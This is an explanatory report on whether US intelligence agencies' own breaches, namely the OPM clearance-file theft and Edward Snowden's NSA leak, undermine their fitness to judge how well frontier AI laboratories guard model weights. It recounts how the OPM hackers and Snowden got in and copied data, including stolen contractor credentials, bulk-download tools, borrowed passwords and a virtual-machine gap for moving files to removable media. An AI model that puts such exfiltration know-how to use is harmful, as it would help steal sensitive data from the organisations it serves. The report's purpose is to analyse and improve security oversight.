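# Whether intelligence agencies' own breaches undermine their credibility as assessors of AI laboratory security

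## What a security assessor does and why state agencies claim the role

Frontier AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their most valuable products are computer files, which foreign intelligence services have good reason to want. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well a company guards these files, so proposals for governing AI often call for a security assessor, a body that examines an organisation's security and judges how good it is. State agencies are frequent candidates, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks.

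Several of these agencies, and other parts of their governments, have lost secrets, both to foreign hackers and to their own employees and contractors. Whether those breaches make an agency unfit to judge the laboratories depends on what an assessor has to do and on which agency lost which secrets.

### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Whoever copies the weights has nearly all of the model. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins,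 but this is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

Money is only part of a state's reason to steal a model. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it can do none of this to someone running a stolen copy. These controls matter more now that models have become good at hacking. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Also, nobody outside a company sees its best models at first. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimated that these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026, and argued that a foreign state which stole one could attack with better tools than US defenders had. The institute is an advocacy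 group that favours more government access, but this part of its argument depends only on the time lag being real.

States can also gain a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cyber agency warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Securing the weights does little against distillation, because the rival never accesses the files.

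The usual standard for assessing protection against theft of model weights comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts, including six government information security specialists. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, money and time behind an operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL-1 to SL-5, and a laboratory at a given level can probably stop an attacker of that class.

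| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL-2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL-3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders (employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
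| SL-4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL-5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The step from SL-3 to SL-4, where the attacker changes from a criminal gang to a government, matters most for the choice of assessor. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL-3 in December 2026. Reuters could not verify the report.

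### What an assessor does

An assessor's work has four parts, and a body can be good at some and bad at others.

An assessor needs a standard that defines adequate protection, such as RAND's security levels. The NSA also issues standards. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a December 2026 advisory in which the agency told government bodies that work with national security systems to move to stronger encryption, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

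Then someone has to test the organisation against the standard. Part of this is paperwork and interviews. The more searching part uses a red team, a group of authorised testers who attack the system to find its weaknesses. If a laboratory's policy allows only twenty people to read the model weights, for example, the red team checks whether anyone else can.

Inside government, the assessor's verdict often takes the form of accreditation, an organisation's formal approval of a system to operate after a security review. A laboratory might instead get a rating on RAND's scale, and a regulator, customer or insurer would decide how far to rely on it.

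Finally, the assessor keeps what it has learned, and a history of breaches matters most here. An assessor that has tested a laboratory properly has a list of its unrepaired weaknesses and knows which employees can access the model weights. Stealing this information may be easier than finding the weaknesses independently, and if one agency assesses every laboratory, one theft exposes them all. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the US government's programme for testing models, noting that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

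### The state bodies in question

People who invoke "the government's" record on security usually have several quite different organisations in mind.

The NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) are intelligence agencies that steal other countries' secrets. The NSA does this mainly by intercepting communications and breaking into networks. The CIA relies mainly on human sources, though it has also built its own hacking tools. The NSA also protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information.

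The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and does no spying. It defends civilian federal networks, can issue binding directives to the departments that run them, and helps hospitals, utilities and other infrastructure operators. It has less standing in AI matters than its name suggests. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026, when Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos Preview, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had the model and CISA did not.

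That testing institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. CAISI works by agreement with companies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Officials from other agencies take part through a group that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. The announcement describes tests of the models' capabilities and mentions no inspection of the companies' own networks.

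The rest are ordinary departments. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources department, has held some of the most sensitive records in the country, but it has never claimed any expertise in judging other people's security. A theft there is evidence about how the federal government looks after data, but it is very little evidence about whether the NSA's testers are any good.

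### The case for the agencies

The argument for using intelligence agencies starts from the last two rows of RAND's table, SL-4 and SL-5, where the attackers are states. An assessor who certifies that a laboratory can withstand a foreign intelligence service has to know how such services work, and much of that knowledge is secret. RAND's researchers looked for proof that each method they listed for stealing weights had been used in a real attack. For a small number of advanced methods used by some states, they found no public evidence and relied instead on several experts who testified that real cases existed, so even the public standard rests partly on the word of people with access to secrets.

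The agencies also see current threats. An agency that has penetrated a foreign hacking unit may know which laboratory the unit is targeting and through which supplier. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, is among those who want the laboratories to receive classified threat assessments, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). But the agencies could share this intelligence with a laboratory while another body assessed its security.

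State agencies also have the advantage of cleared staff. Most private testers cannot read the classified material, and Representative Josh Gottheimer cited their lack of clearances and capacity as a reason they could not replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances is a practical obstacle that a government could remove by granting them to outsiders.

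Legal authority is currently the weakest part of the agencies' case. The NSA can set rules for national security systems, but a private laboratory's servers do not become one merely because they hold something valuable. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), saw no obvious basis in existing national-security statutes for compelling developers to submit their models. The government did compel a laboratory to act in June 2026, but through the Commerce Department, which invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both from all users until Commerce relaxed the controls later that month.

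### What Washington has assigned

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement, and participation is voluntary. However, a developer cannot opt out of the measurement and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

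Before the order was signed, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Soon after the signing, reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings prompted a letter of protest from Senator Budd's office (2026). The senator wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together.

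None of this amounts to assessing a laboratory's security. The classified benchmark measures what a model could do in an attacker's hands, whereas a security assessment measures how hard it would be for the attacker to obtain the model. A model that can break into banks needs stronger protection than one that cannot, but a laboratory could protect a high-scoring model very well or hardly at all. The order's only security provision says that access must come with suitable requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, which govern how the government protects what it receives.

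The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, meanwhile told a conference, "We want access to all the models," as Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Access might mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or using it to test classified networks for weaknesses. Kosiba did not name the companies involved, and his remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running. In each of these arrangements the NSA is a customer of the laboratories, which makes its role as their assessor awkward.

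The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the order, comes closest to giving agencies an assignment on laboratory defences. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, assistance with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. Joint red-team exercises do test defences, but the memorandum sets no standard for the laboratories to meet and does not require the agencies to reach a verdict, and companies can decline to take part.

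Later bodies were no closer to being security assessors. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described as a task force that would reach out to AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public. A Justice Department task force followed in November to handle investigations and prosecutions, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The leading companies also promised, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Those auditors work for the companies and are to monitor the safety of the models.

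Congress had several bills before it:

- S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, and recertify at least every 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes reporting duties, with no mention of anyone checking the reports by attack.
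- The AI Cyber Defense Act, the subject of MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would have NIST work with industry on voluntary standards against distillation.
- Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make NSA review of powerful models mandatory, but the review would cover the models' dangerous capabilities.

Sponsors introduced all three proposals in the autumn, and none had visibly advanced by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a fourth, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision.

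As of early December 2026, no public order or statute appears to have made any US agency responsible for judging how well the laboratories protect their weights. NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex, which could assign that role.

### Four questions to ask of a breached agency

Because no one holds the role, an agency's record has to serve as evidence of how it would do the job. Four questions cover the parts of the work described above.

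An agency's skill as an assessor is its ability to find weaknesses. A skilled red team, for example, can get from one employee's stolen password to the servers that hold the model weights.

Practice is whether the agency follows its own standard. An agency that tells others to limit what administrators can copy but lets its own administrators copy anything fails on practice, even if its advice is sound.

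Custody is whether it can protect what it learns, such as a laboratory's list of unrepaired weaknesses.

Candour means that an agency detects its own failures and admits them. A candid agency finds an intruder itself and warns the people affected, rather than learning of a theft from the newspapers and then playing down the damage.

These four questions apply to every breach described below, because a single breach can be evidence both for and against an agency's competence as an assessor. If thieves steal an agency's hacking tools and the tools work everywhere, the agency has shown great skill in making them and very poor custody of them, and a laboratory deciding whether to let its testers in would need to know both.

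## The theft of US personnel and clearance records, 2013–2015

Between 2012 and 2015, hackers moved through the network of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and copied files on more than 20 million people. DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* (2015) reports that US officials privately blamed the Chinese government, which has consistently denied the accusation. Independent auditors from OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious security weaknesses since 2007, so the case is mostly evidence about what an assessor's findings achieve when nobody has to act on them.

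### What a clearance file contains

People who need access to classified information fill in a form called the SF-86, which is 127 pages long according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Investigators then check the answers. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that the file often records whether the applicant has seen someone about a mental health condition, used illegal drugs or got into financial trouble through gambling. It also covers the applicant's family and friends.

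The government collects all this to find applicants whom a foreign service could pressure or bribe, and a foreign service with the files can look for the same people. Soon after the disclosure, Robert Knake argued in *The OPM Hack* that commentators were exaggerating the blackmail risk. Nobody can threaten to tell the government about drug use that an applicant has already declared, and he knew of only one case since the Second World War in which blackmail had played a part in a government employee giving up secrets.

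However, the files have uses besides blackmail. In Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, former officials described a fear that China would study what the government looked for in applicants and prepare its own agents to meet those criteria. US intelligence agencies changed their screening procedures in response.

### How the hackers got in and stayed

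The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) has the fullest chronology. The committee's Republican staff wrote it after a year's investigation, and the committee's Democrats partly rejected it. The staff dated the first access to July 2012, according to Identity Week, but conceded that the details of the entry were unclear because OPM could see so little of the traffic on its own network.

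US-CERT warned OPM of the intrusion on 20 March 2014. US-CERT was a Department of Homeland Security team that helped agencies deal with intrusions, and it later became part of CISA. The two organisations chose to watch the hacker, whom House staff called X1, hoping to learn what X1 was after. Hackers took manuals that described OPM's systems and the people who ran them.

On 7 May a second hacker, X2, logged in with the credentials of an employee at KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. The Register (2016) explained that a stolen password was enough because OPM did not require a second proof of identity. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor, a hidden way back in. In 2020, hackers again reached federal networks through a trusted outside company, this time a software supplier.

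OPM and US-CERT saw X1 install keyloggers on several database administrators' computers and feared that X1 would soon reach the clearance files. On 27 May they tried to evict X1 in an operation they called the "Big Bang", shutting down servers and cleaning the infected machines. OPM was confident that the operation had worked, and it probably had against X1, but nobody had noticed X2.

X2 copied the clearance files in July and August 2014, according to Krebs on Security. An earlier Homeland Security timeline gave June as the most active month. In December the hackers took 4.2 million personnel records that OPM kept in an Interior Department data centre. In late March 2015 they began taking fingerprints. OPM found the first sign of X2 on 15 April 2015, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint login. A contract employee had traced the outgoing data to a suspicious internet address, CBS News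 reported.

OPM eventually found that the hackers had taken 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and background-investigation data on 21.5 million people. Many of the 4.2 million people in the personnel records were also in the investigation files, so the combined total was a little over 22 million. The fingerprints may be the most lasting loss, since people cannot change them as they would a password. These figures are uncertain. Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, said that OPM had monitored its network too poorly for anyone ever to know everything that was taken, according to Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future* (2016).

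### The dispute over the cause

The Republican staff concluded that OPM could have prevented the theft. They blamed its leaders for ignoring the inspector general, failing to prioritise resources for cybersecurity and leaving out basic controls, above all a second proof of identity at login. The White House budget office had told agencies to use identity cards as that second proof by the start of fiscal year 2012. OPM introduced a second proof for remote logins in early 2015, after the theft of the clearance files.

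Figures for OPM's progress before then conflict. Chaffetz said that it required identity cards of only 1 percent of users, while the inspector general's auditors found that over 95 percent of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network by September 2014. The two figures may measure different things, since a card reader on an office computer does not stop someone from logging in elsewhere with a contractor's password.

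The staff also found that OPM's head of security operations had recommended a detection tool from Cylance after the March 2014 alert. His superiors did not deploy it until after the April 2015 discovery, SecurityWeek reported.

The committee's Democrats replied the same day in *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), arguing that the Republicans had neglected contractors' role and unfairly blamed OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour. The hackers had used a contractor's credentials and stolen data from contractors too. The Democrats also credited OPM with catching X2 using tools that Seymour had deployed, and said that no one in the intelligence community had noticed the hackers.

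The Democrats were right that X2 got in with a contractor's credentials, but OPM had decided to allow logins with only a password. Their claim about detection is strong for X2, because OPM's own staff, not an intelligence agency, discovered it. The claim doesn't hold for X1, because US-CERT had raised the alarm.

### An auditor without power

Federal law requires a yearly audit of each agency's computer security, and OPM's inspector general audits OPM. The auditors reported in fiscal year 2007 that OPM lacked proper security policies, and in 2009 that it had no central team to enforce them, according to *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (Esser, 2015), the House committee testimony of the inspector general's head of audits. The people responsible for security in individual offices often had no security training and did the work on top of another full-time job.

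The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorization. Two of the 11 belonged to the office in charge of background investigations, and the auditors noted that weaknesses there could affect national security. Another two were shared platforms that hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM ran itself. OPM also had no complete list of its servers and databases, and none of its 47 major applications required an identity card.

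The auditors thought authorizations lapsed partly because the offices that owned the systems faced no consequences. They recommended that OPM's director consider shutting the lapsed systems down, but OPM shut down none of them. OPM's technology office promised to keep authorizations current without interrupting the agency's work, and it disputed the auditors' rating of the problem as a "material weakness", the most serious rating they gave.

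The auditors worked from April to September 2014, while X2 was copying the clearance files, and did not find X2. They relied on interviews, documents and scans of selected servers, and acknowledged that these methods would not necessarily reveal every significant problem. A red team that tried to get in with a contractor's password might have shown OPM how easy it was.

In the same audit, the auditors raised their rating of OPM's security management by one step because OPM had approved and funded a reorganisation, though it had not yet completed it. They had also stopped listing authorizations as a concern in 2012, the year to which House staff dated the first intrusion. These improvements in paperwork and planning did not show whether an intruder was already in OPM's systems.

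Even so, the auditors were right about the most important weakness, and the people who could have forced a repair had the information. The audit results went every year to the White House budget office, which reported on them to Congress. An accurate audit can be useful without enforcement if its readers can protect themselves, as a bank can by refusing to use a supplier that fails. Applicants for a security clearance did not have that protection, because they had to give OPM their data.

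Giving the inspector general the power to shut systems down would have solved only part of the problem. Switching off the background-investigation systems would probably have delayed clearances across the government, so a cautious official might never have used the power. A valid authorization would not have stopped X2, who had a working password, unless the review had led OPM to require a second proof of identity, which the auditors were already recommending separately. The power to make OPM fix that weakness by a deadline would have been more useful than the power to make it complete the authorization paperwork.

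OPM's problems with security authorization continued after the theft. The agency suspended all authorization work in fiscal year 2015 while it rebuilt its network, and the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) found that the suspension had further weakened its security. An AI laboratory that received a bad security rating today would be about as free to ignore it as OPM was, although its customers and insurers could respond.

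### Whose job it was to warn OPM

Senator Ron Wyden thought the intelligence agencies should have seen the danger. In August 2015, he wrote to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which protects the government against foreign spies (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, 2015). He asked whether the centre had identified the clearance database as a vulnerability before the theft, whether it had advised OPM on securing it, and whether the government needed to keep records going back to 1985.

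William Evanina, the centre's director, replied that the law made the budget office and Homeland Security responsible for overseeing agencies' information security, and inspectors general responsible for evaluating it each year. He said his office had no authority to point out computer vulnerabilities to agencies or recommend fixes. He defended keeping old records because investigators need to assess people over long periods. The Intercept (2015) reported that Wyden called this "a bureaucratic response to a massive counterintelligence failure". Wyden accepted that the centre need not give technical advice, but insisted that it should identify vulnerable data so that others could protect it.

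Evanina's account of his legal powers may well be correct, but it did not answer Wyden's first question, as the blog emptywheel's *National Counterintelligence Director Evanina about OPM Breach* pointed out. The centre could have recognised, without inspecting any servers, that a foreign service would want the database. If it did, nothing in the reply suggests that it told OPM.

This weakens one part of the case for using intelligence agencies as assessors. Their knowledge of foreign spies helps an organisation only if someone has a duty to pass it on. An AI laboratory could be in OPM's position if the agencies that know who is targeting it have no duty to warn it.

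### The harm to intelligence officers

The CIA did its own background checks, so its officers were not in OPM's files, but their absence could also expose them. OPM held the background checks of State Department employees, so a CIA officer posing as a diplomat would appear on the embassy's staff list but have no matching file. Anyone with both sets of names could look for those missing from the files.

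The CIA withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution, according to anonymous officials in a Washington Post story reprinted by HeraldNet as *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*. CNN (2015) reported that US officials had also concluded that NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency employees assigned to China were at risk of exposure.

Knake doubted that the damage would be so great. He argued that if comparing two lists could expose an officer, the CIA should have foreseen it and was to blame. He also thought the government could limit the harm because it knew what the hackers had taken. But in September 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the intelligence agencies did not know specifically whose records had been stolen.

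Former officials told Foreign Policy that, from around 2013, Chinese operatives were quickly identifying undercover CIA officers in Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as they cleared passport control. The officials believed that China had combined several stolen datasets, including travel, health and personnel records.

The clearance files were stolen a year after the pattern began, so they cannot explain how it started, though they probably made it easier to identify CIA officers. The hackers may have taken other data from OPM earlier, and China had been building databases of air passengers since about 2010.

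Foreign Policy also described a worse loss that did not involve OPM. From 2010 to about 2012, Chinese officials exploited a flaw in the online system the CIA used to communicate with its agents, and imprisoned or killed dozens of people. That failure of its own system counts more against the CIA as an assessor than the theft from OPM does.

### Answers to the four questions

OPM did not test other organisations' security, so the relevant evidence of skill is the record of US-CERT, whose work CISA inherited. US-CERT noticed data leaving OPM's network, which OPM had missed. It then helped plan an operation that removed only one of the two hackers. It was better at detecting the intrusion than at establishing its extent, which an assessor needs to do well.

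OPM did not follow the budget office's rules on identity cards or system authorizations. The inspector general's office also had a lapse, because it co-owned one of the 11 systems that lacked authorization. That system tracked audit recommendations and held no personal data.

The theft matters most here because vetting laboratory staff and private testers could create more files of the kind that X2 copied. The White House memorandum of June 2026 offers laboratories help with vetting staff, and private testers would also have to be investigated before they were cleared to read classified material. Since the theft, the Defense Department has taken over most background investigations from OPM, so a laboratory would need to know how well that department protects these files.

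The House staff accused OPM of misleading the public about the extent of the damage and making false statements to Congress. OPM's leadership replied that management had made cybersecurity a top priority, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

OPM was slow to help investigators. It sent the House Oversight Committee more than 175 pages of visitor logs, almost entirely blacked out. It also wiped a security company's device before returning it on 20 August 2015. The committee's staff wrote that a preservation order was in force, but they dated the order to 21 August, so this charge is weaker than they suggested. US-CERT took nearly four months to hand over its documents.

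A former counterintelligence executive told Foreign Policy that US intelligence officials had known of an initial hack at OPM in 2012, two years before US-CERT's warning. This is one anonymous person's recollection, and it conflicts with the Democrats' finding that no one in the intelligence community had detected the hackers. If it is true, the agencies knew that OPM had an intruder and either did not warn it or warned it ineffectively.

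## Edward Snowden's removal of NSA documents, 2013

Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, began copying classified documents in July 2012, nearly two years before hackers used another contractor's password to steal OPM's clearance files. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave archives of the documents to journalists. The NSA sets security rules for others, so its lapses count for more than OPM's. Its repairs after the leak are better evidence about its credibility as an assessor than the leak is, since any large organisation can employ someone who decides to betray it.

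On 5 June 2013, the Guardian published the first story, about the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. Later stories revealed that the agency was breaking into the private networks of companies including Google and Yahoo. Newspapers also reported that the NSA had weakened an encryption standard, a charge that gives a laboratory some reason to be wary of the agency's security advice.

### How Snowden copied the files

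The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied instead on NSA documents and on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Officials redacted many passages before releasing the review.

Snowden worked for Dell, an NSA contractor, and his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. According to the committee, none of his methods required advanced computer skills. He started with wget and DownThemAll, two programs that copy many files at once. Administrators on the NSA's classified networks could use both for legitimate work. He gave the programs lists of web addresses, and when internal pages were numbered in order, he wrote a short script to collect them.

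He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. He also persuaded several colleagues to share their security credentials, which let him open files that his own access did not cover. One of those colleagues later lost a security clearance and resigned.

At first Snowden stored the files he copied on his own network drive. A fellow administrator noticed how much space they took up and asked what he was doing, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his job. The NSA's monitoring raised no alarm over the volume of copying because his job involved large transfers.

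Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. The NSA logged everything users did on ordinary desktop computers connected to its network. In August 2012 he asked for a physical computer that only ran a virtual one. Many people at the site had this arrangement, and he needed no special approval. It left a gap that he used to take files off the network, so that he could put them on removable media such as USB drives. The exact steps are still secret. The committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about the gap.

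In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst in an NSA centre that helped defend military networks. The job gave him access to more documents, but he could not copy them at his new desk. He drove twenty minutes back to his old office after hours to copy files, although he had no work reason to go there.

### The missing controls

The committee thought that fairly simple controls would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of bulk-download programs, disabled removable-media drives on the computers of staff who did not need them, and required a second person for every transfer to removable media.

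The government had also missed warnings about Snowden himself. His managers at the CIA, where he worked until 2009, had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of an entry in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database. The NSA had checked the database before approving him in 2009 but did not learn of the entry. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have acted on it.

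An OPM contractor, U.S. Information Services, reviewed Snowden's clearance in 2011 and found nothing against him. Its investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors, and found no character references beyond the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

### How the NSA found out, and what it could count

On 15 May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment. Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June, the first working day after his leave ended. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the Guardian published its first story. On this chronology, the NSA missed ten months of copying and learned of it from a contractor and a newspaper.

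NSA investigators could later reconstruct Snowden's methods from the traces he had left on the network, but they had more trouble establishing what he had taken. The House Intelligence Committee put the total at more than 1.5 million documents, not counting 374,000 blank ones, from the NSA's internal network and another that the intelligence agencies share. Its review gave the number as a fact, but the press release that accompanied the declassified version, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), called it an estimate.

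Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from Snowden, disputed the number in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee’s Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" every document Snowden could reach. He also cited Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, who had said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded.

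Gellman had a stake in the matter, since he had published stories from the documents and was writing a book about them. But the officials he quoted had no reason to flatter Snowden, and their statements suggest that 1.5 million is an upper estimate. Gellman also claimed he had seen records showing that the committee was wrong about Snowden's schooling and army discharge. If Gellman is right, these errors weaken the committee's account of Snowden's character more than its account of his methods, which came largely from the NSA's technical investigation. Gellman was replying to the executive summary because the full review was still secret.

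The NSA could not establish how many documents Snowden took, which matters here because a laboratory that suffered a similar theft would want to know whether the thief had taken its complete model weights.

### Secure the Net

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures against insiders. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, but that month the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

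Congress ordered the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The auditors chose seven measures on privileged access, the extra powers that system administrators and others need to run a network. Between January and July 2016 they visited four NSA sites, read policies and interviewed staff. They also tried to get into server racks and tested whether login controls kept people out of systems they had no permission to use. They reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which remained classified until 2017.

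| What the NSA promised | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new model of system administration, with access in tiers | Effective |
| A count of system administrators, and removal of privileges from people who did not need them | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial: server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| A second proof of identity for administrators | Partial: some high-risk users did not need one |
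| Technology to monitor what privileged users do | Not effective: it did not cover all of their activity |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective: the number rose |
| Fewer people with permission to move data on removable media | Not effective: the number rose |

The last two rows show how the NSA came to report unfinished work as complete. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013 the agency revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply. It then used the resulting number to report a reduction, although the auditors thought that number should have been the baseline for measuring one. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

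The NSA did much the same with the people allowed to use removable media. Its list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so officials made an estimate that they admitted they could not support. In early 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted this permission to apply. Fewer people applied than officials had estimated, so they declared the measure complete. They then approved more and more people over the following year.

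The auditors repeatedly asked for figures from before and after these purges, and the NSA could not provide them. For some measures, officials wrote the internal report after they had reported the measure as complete. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General attributed the problem to the lack of a strategy. NSA officials had never defined what completing a measure meant, so they could not tell when one was complete.

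The NSA agreed with all the recommendations and called its progress "a good news story". It argued that it had acted urgently after an unforeseen event, and that no defence could remove the insider threat entirely. The auditors accepted both points but did not soften their findings. The agency had agreed to expand two-factor authentication and monitoring but had not committed to covering every administrator, so the auditors asked it to reconsider.

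The NSA's defence is reasonable for the first few months, when stopping another leak mattered more than keeping good records. It is much weaker for the claims the agency made to Congress in June 2015, after having two years to check them.

The CIA had a similar gap. The House committee cited a 2016 finding by the CIA's inspector general that the agency had not yet introduced two-factor authentication for general or privileged users of its main systems.

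### Later audits

The NSA's inspector general began publishing unclassified reports in 2018, starting with the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress, 1 October 2017 to 31 March 2018*, which let outsiders follow some of the repairs. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that, five years after the leak, the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access to its data centres and equipment rooms, a rule Alexander had introduced in response to Snowden. According to MeriTalk, the inspector general also found that the NSA had no authoritative inventory of its systems.

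Defense One (2019) reported the same problem with two-person access a year later. The inspector general also reported that security plans for NSA systems were often inaccurate or incomplete, and that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer who advises companies on insider risk, found the same three problems in an inspector general's report from about 2021.

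The NSA's yearly security audits use a five-level scale, and the White House budget office counts a programme as effective from level 4. In the most recent results, from 2024, all nine areas had reached at least level 2, which means that the agency had defined its policies, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals.

An independent accounting firm carried out the 2025 audit, summarised in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The firm made 13 findings and judged that the NSA's overall programme was not effective as of 31 May 2025. It blamed managers for not consistently enforcing the security rules that applied to the agency. The public summary does not describe the individual findings, so it is unclear whether any of them concern the controls that Snowden evaded.

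The auditors were judging how well the NSA managed its security, so a low rating on this scale does not mean that a foreign service could easily break into the agency. OPM's experience showed that such ratings are a poor guide to actual intrusions. But a laboratory would have good reason to object if the NSA failed it for inconsistent enforcement.

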